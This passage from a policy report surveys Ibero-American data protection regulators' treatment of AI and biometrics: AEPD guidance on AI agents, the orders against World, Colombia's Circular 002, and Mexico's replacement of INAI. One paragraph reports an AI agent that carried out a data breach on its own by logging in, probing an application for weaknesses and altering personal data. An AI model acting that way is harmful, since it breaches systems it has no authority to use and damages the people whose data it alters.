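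On 3 December 2026, the AEPD (2026) published a new guide on using biometrics to control access to buildings. It distinguishes identifying someone among many people from verifying a claimed identity, which requires only one comparison. In both cases, the organisation must check whether a less intrusive method would work equally well. An employer can rely on workers' consent only if the workers have a real alternative, such as a card, and face no penalty for choosing it.

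### Advice on AI agents

In February 2026, the AEPD published guidance for organisations on AI agents. In *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, Iglesias highlights how hard it is to work out who is responsible for what when an agent uses outside services. The agency says the controller must design and document the data flows. An employer is still responsible if its agent sends a sick note to the wrong service.

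In October the agency followed this with ten recommendations for users. It advised them to set clear limits, avoid giving agents permanent authorisations, and review the agent's memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026). Users can follow this advice only if the developer lets them see and delete what the agent has stored.

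Attackers can also use AI agents. On 14 September 2026, the AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* described the first report the agency had received of a data breach carried out by an AI agent. The agent logged in, searched the application for weaknesses on its own, and was then able to change personal data and open invoices. This account comes from the attacked organisation, and the AEPD had not yet analysed it. The agency cautioned that one case does not establish a trend.

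### A fine for a fake nude

Spanish media reported in November 2025 that the AEPD had fined someone 2,000 euros for spreading an AI-generated fake nude image of a girl. Early payment and an admission of responsibility reduced the fine to 1,200 euros.

As in Brazil's Grok case, the agency treated a fabricated picture of a real person as that person's data, but it pursued the individual who spread the image, not the platform. This approach can compensate for very little of the harm, and it requires a separate case for every person who shares a picture. In January 2026 the agency also published a note on people's images in generative AI. According to *Spain* (2026), a summary by the law firm ECIJA, the agency warned that such images can do harm even if nobody publishes them.

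### The orders against World

World, formerly Worldcoin, scans people's irises to prove that each user is a unique human. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded the project, and the San Francisco company Tools for Humanity develops it. Users have typically received cryptocurrency for signing up. The cases against World concern biometrics and bear on AI only indirectly, mainly because World promotes its service as a defence against bots and AI-driven fraud. They are still useful for comparison because authorities in Spain, Brazil and Colombia all acted against the same company over the same practice.

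#### Spain, March 2024

The AEPD ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting and using personal data in Spain and to block the data it already held. People had complained that the company gave them too little information, scanned minors and did not let users withdraw their consent. Iris data used to identify someone are sensitive data under the GDPR, so these problems could leave the company without a valid legal basis for using them.

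Tools for Humanity had its European establishment in Bavaria, and Germany has separate authorities for its states, so the Bavarian authority was in charge. The AEPD acted anyway by using Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows an authority to take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months. The company accused the AEPD of bypassing EU law and describing its technology inaccurately. It asked Spain's National Court to suspend the order, but the court refused within days. Portugal's authority ordered a similar 90-day suspension later in March.

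Before the Spanish order was due to expire in June, the company promised not to resume in Spain until the end of 2024 or until Bavaria reached a final decision. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority ordered World to set up a deletion procedure that complied with the GDPR and to erase some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, arguing that its newer system makes the iris codes anonymous. If a court accepted this, the GDPR would no longer apply to those codes.

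#### Brazil, January 2025

The ANPD's preventive measure was much narrower. It prohibited World from offering cryptocurrency or any other payment for an iris scan, but World could still scan people without paying them. Under the LGPD, consent to the use of sensitive data must be freely given, and the ANPD considered that payment could distort the choice, especially for people who badly needed the money.

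World said it complied with Brazilian law and asked the ANPD to reconsider. The board refused in February, and the company paused its scans. In March the board refused again and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais a day, the same as in the Meta case. The company's decision to stop scanning altogether suggests that few Brazilians would have come without the payment, which supports the ANPD's reasoning.

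#### Colombia, October 2025

Colombia's regulator, the SIC, went furthest. It ordered World's "immediate and permanent" closure, banned it from processing any personal data in the country, and told it to delete the iris templates and codes it held. World had nearly two million registered users in Colombia at the time, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*.

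The SIC found five violations of Colombia's data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012. Like the ANPD, it concluded that the payments had influenced people's choice, and it also found that World had not told people clearly what it would do with the images. World replied that the SIC had assessed outdated policies and technology. It said that it does not store biometric data and confirms consent several times, and that the token is optional and separate from verification. It is unclear whether the company has since had the order changed.

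#### Did the three authorities work together?

No shared procedure seems to have linked the three orders. EU law connected Spain's authority to Bavaria's and gave other European authorities a say in the Bavarian decision, but Brazil and Colombia had no part in that process. The Ibero-American network, whose secretariat the AEPD holds, has no such process. The ANPD and the SIC could read the Spanish order and borrow its arguments, but each had to investigate World for itself. World was therefore able to open its largest shop yet in Bogotá about a year and a half after the AEPD had stopped it in Spain, and less than two months before the Colombian order.

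## What have Colombia, Argentina and Uruguay asked of AI developers, and what changed when Mexico dissolved INAI?

Colombia's data protection authority has given companies binding instructions on AI, while Argentina's and Uruguay's have offered recommendations. Mexico's authority, INAI, had also published recommendations before the country abolished it and moved its data protection work to a government ministry in March 2025.

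### Colombia's Circular 002

The Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC) set out Colombia's instructions in Circular 002 of 21 August 2024, *Lineamientos sobre el Tratamiento de Datos personales en Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). They apply to every organisation that the SIC supervises on data protection, including lenders and credit bureaus. The SIC issued them under two existing laws, a 2008 law on credit and financial data and a general data protection law, Law 1581 of 2012. Both apply whatever technology a company uses, and the Constitutional Court confirmed in 2024 that this includes AI.

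A company that wants to process personal data in an AI system must assess its plan against four criteria. The processing must be able to achieve its aim, the aim must serve a constitutional purpose, no milder measure may work equally well, and the harm to people's control over their data must not outweigh the benefits. Judges use much the same test to decide whether a law restricts a right too far, but here the company applies it to its own product and has an interest in the result.

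If the system is likely to pose a high risk, the company must also write a privacy impact study before designing and developing it. The study has to describe the processing in detail, identify and classify the risks to people, and set out measures to address those risks. The SIC wants the study earlier than the AEPD did in Spain's CV case, where the AEPD wanted the assessment before the company switched the tool on. But because the SIC ties the study to design and development, it is less clear what a company must do if it buys a finished system.

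Under another instruction, a company that doesn't know what damage its processing could do must either refrain from it or take precautions if the damage could be serious and irreversible. Refraining would rule out a lot of AI development, while the option to take precautions is so vague that most companies could claim to have chosen it.

#### Publicly available data

The SIC distinguishes data that anyone can find from data that are public by nature, such as a person's profession or the contents of official gazettes and most final court judgments. A company needs a person's prior, express and informed authorisation for private, semi-private or sensitive data, even if the data are on an open website. The SIC cites its November 2023 orders to LinkedIn in support of this position.

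The SIC's rule is stricter than the network's AI Standards of November 2026, which allow a developer to argue that it has a legitimate interest. If the SIC enforced its rule literally, a developer could train a language model on Colombian court judgments but not on Colombians' blogs and social media posts, because it could never collect all the authorisations. Meta's compromise in Brazil, which included people unless they objected, would probably fail in Colombia because silence is not express authorisation.

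#### Privacy by design

Privacy by design means building privacy protection into a system from the start. The SIC suggests doing this with differential privacy, a set of mathematical techniques for analysing data without revealing what any one person contributed. In one version, a trusted organisation holds the real data and answers questions about it without exposing individuals. In the other, each person adds random noise to their own data before sharing it, so nobody has to trust a central organisation. More noise gives more privacy but less accurate results.

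The SIC presents differential privacy as one way to comply, so a company may choose another. But its circular also requires anyone who trains AI on personal data to use mathematical techniques that prevent identification. Few developers of large language models could promise to prevent it, because these models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data.

### How a lender would apply the circular

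A lender in Bogotá that wants a model to score loan applicants should assume the risk is high and write the impact study before building it, because a wrong score can lead to someone losing a home or a business.

The lender then has to test each kind of data it wants to use. Repayment records should pass easily, because they bear directly on whether someone will repay. Social media posts are much harder to justify. Even if people who post about gambling default slightly more often, the lender would have to show that the posts add information that repayment records lack, and that the gain is worth the intrusion. It would also need authorisation from everyone whose posts it used, including the past customers in its training data.

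The data must be true, complete, exact and up to date. A model that still counts a repaid debt would break this rule. The meaning of "complete" is less clear for a 19-year-old who has never borrowed, because even a careful lender will have almost nothing on file about that applicant.

An applicant can ask at any time what the lender has done with their data, and the lender has to answer. But the circular does not give applicants the right to have a person review a rejection, or specifically require the lender to explain how the model reached its score. These two protections are probably the most useful to a rejected applicant, and the network's general Standards include both for decisions based on a contract.

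### Can the SIC punish a company that ignores the circular?

The SIC can enforce the circular, although the circular contains no penalties of its own. Law 1581 lets the SIC issue instructions and requires controllers to follow them, so ignoring the circular can itself break the law. The Constitutional Court reviewed the SIC's functions in 2011 and said they include investigation and punishment. The SIC's powers extend to closing an operation, as it did when it ordered World to close in Colombia.

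A 2015 decree also requires controllers to be able to show, when the SIC asks, that they have taken appropriate and effective measures. A lender with no impact study would have little evidence that it had done so.

Such a company could still argue in court that the SIC had demanded more than the law does. The rule on authorisation has a stronger legal basis than the duty to write an impact study, which might be the easiest requirement to challenge because the SIC cites no specific article for it and seems to derive it from the general principle of accountability.

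It is unclear whether the SIC has applied the circular in a case against an AI company. It opened its ChatGPT investigation the year before issuing the circular.

### Argentina's guide

Argentina's authority, the AAIP, published its *Guía para entidades públicas y privadas en materia de Transparencia* in September 2024, after a preliminary version in June. The guide is for AI developers and suppliers, governments, companies that use AI, universities and civil society groups. It came out of an AI programme the agency created in 2023.

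The AAIP divides its advice into four stages of a system's life: design, verification and validation, implementation, and operation and maintenance. In the preliminary version, nine of the 22 pages of advice cover design and seven cover operation. Monitoring a system after launch is sensible because a model that worked well in tests can become less accurate as the people it assesses change. A study written before the design stage, like the one Colombia requires, cannot detect this later loss of accuracy, though the SIC separately tells companies to monitor their risks.

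The guide also covers automated systems that follow fixed rules and do not learn. This is useful because a simple formula, like a neural network, can be used to refuse someone a benefit. The AAIP is particularly concerned with inferences, and gives the example of a system that deduces people's political preferences from the titles of the books they buy online.

The guide's recommendations are not binding. A company that ignores them risks a penalty only if it also breaks Argentina's data protection law. That law has an exception for unrestricted public sources, which might allow scraping that the SIC's instructions prohibit in Colombia. Future of Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the AAIP also drafted a bill to update the law, and that the bill reached Congress after several public consultations.

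It is also unclear whether the AAIP has relied on its guide in any AI case.

### Uruguay's recommendations and its older right to challenge a score

Uruguay's digital government agency, Agesic, and UAIP, which supervises access to public information, wrote the *Recomendaciones sobre Transparencia Algorítmica* for the country's public sector as part of an open-government plan for 2021 to 2024. The data protection authority, the URCDP, contributed so that the recommendations would cover AI and personal data.

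Universidad de los Andes' *Recommendations on algorithmic transparency aimed at state and non-state public bodies* are intended for technical teams in public bodies. They are not binding on those teams, and they are not addressed to private developers, so a lender in Montevideo could ignore them.

OPP, the government's planning and budget office, explains that Uruguay's data protection law lets people challenge an assessment of their work, credit, reliability or conduct if it has legal effects, affects them significantly and relies only on automated processing. They also have a right to know the criteria and program used in the assessment, and can complain to the URCDP if an organisation violates these rights.

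A rejected borrower in Montevideo therefore has a right that Circular 002 does not provide in Bogotá. The word "only" weakens that right, because it leaves lenders the same loophole as "solely" in the GDPR. It is unclear whether the URCDP has ruled on this or any other AI case.

### What INAI did about AI in Mexico

INAI was an autonomous institute responsible for both transparency and data protection. In 2022 it published recommendations on using personal data in AI, written for public and private organisations that develop or use AI. According to the OECD's entry, *Recommendations for the Processing of Personal Data*, they covered the principles and duties of data protection law and how these apply in sectors such as education, health and public security. The entry, last updated in 2024, records no evaluation, so it is hard to tell whether anyone followed them.

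INAI also belonged to the Ibero-American network, as INAI's memorandum with Spain's authority (AEPD, 2020) confirms. The network adopted its 2019 AI documents in Mexico, but it is unclear how much of them INAI wrote.

INAI's most important case in this area concerned FAN ID, a system the Mexican Football Federation introduced to identify spectators after a riot at Querétaro's stadium in March 2022. INAI fined the federation twice that year, for 15 million and 23 million pesos. According to ECIJA (2025), the larger fine was for collecting retina or iris data for facial recognition without proving that people, including minors, had given express written consent.

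The federation challenged the fines, and they were still in litigation in early 2025, according to Plaza de Armas' *Remueve INAI a funcionarios acusados de extorsión por FMF*. In January 2025 the federation's general secretary accused INAI officials of seeking match tickets and recommending a law firm in return for lower fines. Jalisco TV, citing the newspaper *El Universal*, reported that the officials had wanted three tickets each. INAI removed the officials, but its president said this did not prejudge their guilt.

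### Why Mexico abolished INAI

The government argued that autonomous bodies such as INAI cost too much and duplicated work that ministries could do. President Claudia Sheinbaum, a harsh critic of INAI, also cited the football affair as an example of corruption. But the affair can't have been the reason for the abolition, because the federation complained in January 2025, after the 2024 constitutional reform.

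Congress then passed three new laws, one each on transparency, personal data held by public bodies, and personal data in private hands. The Diario Oficial de la Federación published them on 20 March 2025 in the *Decreto por el que se expiden la Ley General de Transparencia* (2025). The Secretariat of Anti-Corruption and Good Government took over INAI's data protection functions the next day, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026).

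Critics objected mainly to the loss of independence. Before the reform, INAI's then president, Blanca Lilia Ibarra, called its possible abolition a setback for human rights, Central Municipal reported. She mentioned that the ministry of public administration might take over from INAI. The Secretariat, which did take over, is that ministry under a new name.

The danger is greatest when the government uses AI. If a welfare ministry used a model trained on unlawfully collected data to choose who received benefits, the Secretariat would have to investigate the ministry. The heads of both bodies sit in the same cabinet, and the president can dismiss either.

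A regulator without full independence can still be tough on companies. Colombia's SIC is also part of the executive, but it issued a stricter order against World than Spain's or Brazil's authority did. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger for cases against the government than for those against technology companies.

### The Secretariat's record so far

On 12 July 2026 the Secretariat fined the football federation 42.8 million pesos, about 2.1 million US dollars, over the same FAN ID system. The fine was slightly larger than INAI's two fines combined and came almost 16 months after the Secretariat took over. Baker McKenzie's *Mexico record USD 2.14 million fine for biometric data processing* (2026) describes it as the Secretariat's first major enforcement action and higher than any fine INAI had issued.

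The federation had collected photographs of fans without telling them that these were sensitive data. It had asked for consent with a website checkbox, which the Secretariat considered too weak to prove that the person concerned had agreed. The violations were in how the federation informed people and documented their consent. Chambers' *SABG's approach to data privacy enforcement following the FAN ID decision* points out that no data had been hacked or leaked. The Secretariat could have imposed a larger fine, since the maximum for a serious violation involving sensitive data is about 75 million pesos.

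The decision could affect AI companies outside football. If photographs collected to identify people are sensitive data, a company building a face recognition system in Mexico would need express written consent, and an ordinary checkbox would not be enough. But the Secretariat's announcement did not give its full reasoning, and the federation could still challenge the fine.

The fine is good evidence that the Secretariat will punish a large private organisation. It is weaker evidence that the Secretariat is independent, because INAI had already investigated the same system and left the Secretariat an open case to finish, and the president had publicly taken an interest in the matter. A decision against a federal ministry would be a better test of independence, but it is unclear whether the Secretariat has made one.

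It has also looked for problems on its own initiative. In September 2026 it announced that it had found someone on Telegram offering 12.9 million personal records from call-centre databases, and had obtained a sample of 13,000. *12.9 millones de datos están a la venta* (Ramírez, 2026) criticises Mexican law for giving companies obligations while supervision is lacking. The case was about the sale of data, not AI, though such records would make automated fraud easier.

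The Secretariat does not appear to have published any guidance on AI, so it has yet to replace INAI's 2022 recommendations. Two other federal bodies, the science ministry and the digital transformation agency, presented a declaration of ethics and good practice for AI in January 2026. Secihti's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026) calls the declaration a roadmap for public policy. Companies still need a data protection authority to explain when they may train a model on personal data.

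The government's argument about duplication has not held up especially well either. Diario Oficial de la Federación's *Ley General de Protección de Datos Personales en Posesión de Sujetos Obligados* (2025) divides supervision of public bodies between the Secretariat and other "guarantor authorities". In October 2025 the Secretariat had to publish a register of the bodies it supervises. For companies, there was less duplication to remove because INAI was already the main authority. The abolition may still have saved money, but it is unclear how much, and a fair calculation would have to include what the Secretariat now spends on the same work.

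### Is Mexico still in the network?

It is unclear whether Mexico still takes part in the Ibero-American network. The Secretariat is the obvious successor to INAI's seat, but Mexican law could give it only INAI's powers within Mexico. The network is voluntary and might not accept a ministry as a member, though the exception for "functionally effective" autonomy in its general Standards might allow one.

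At a meeting in May 2025, two months after INAI closed, the network's members chose an executive committee on which Mexico has no seat. They also approved the network's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, which Marval summarises as high standards, training and closer cooperation. The unanimous vote on the AI Standards that the AEPD announced in November 2026 shows only that no participating member objected.

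Mexico's national authority signed the Global Privacy Assembly's joint statement on AI-generated images in February 2026, so the country has not withdrawn from international work on AI and privacy. But a country can belong to the Assembly without belonging to the Ibero-American network.
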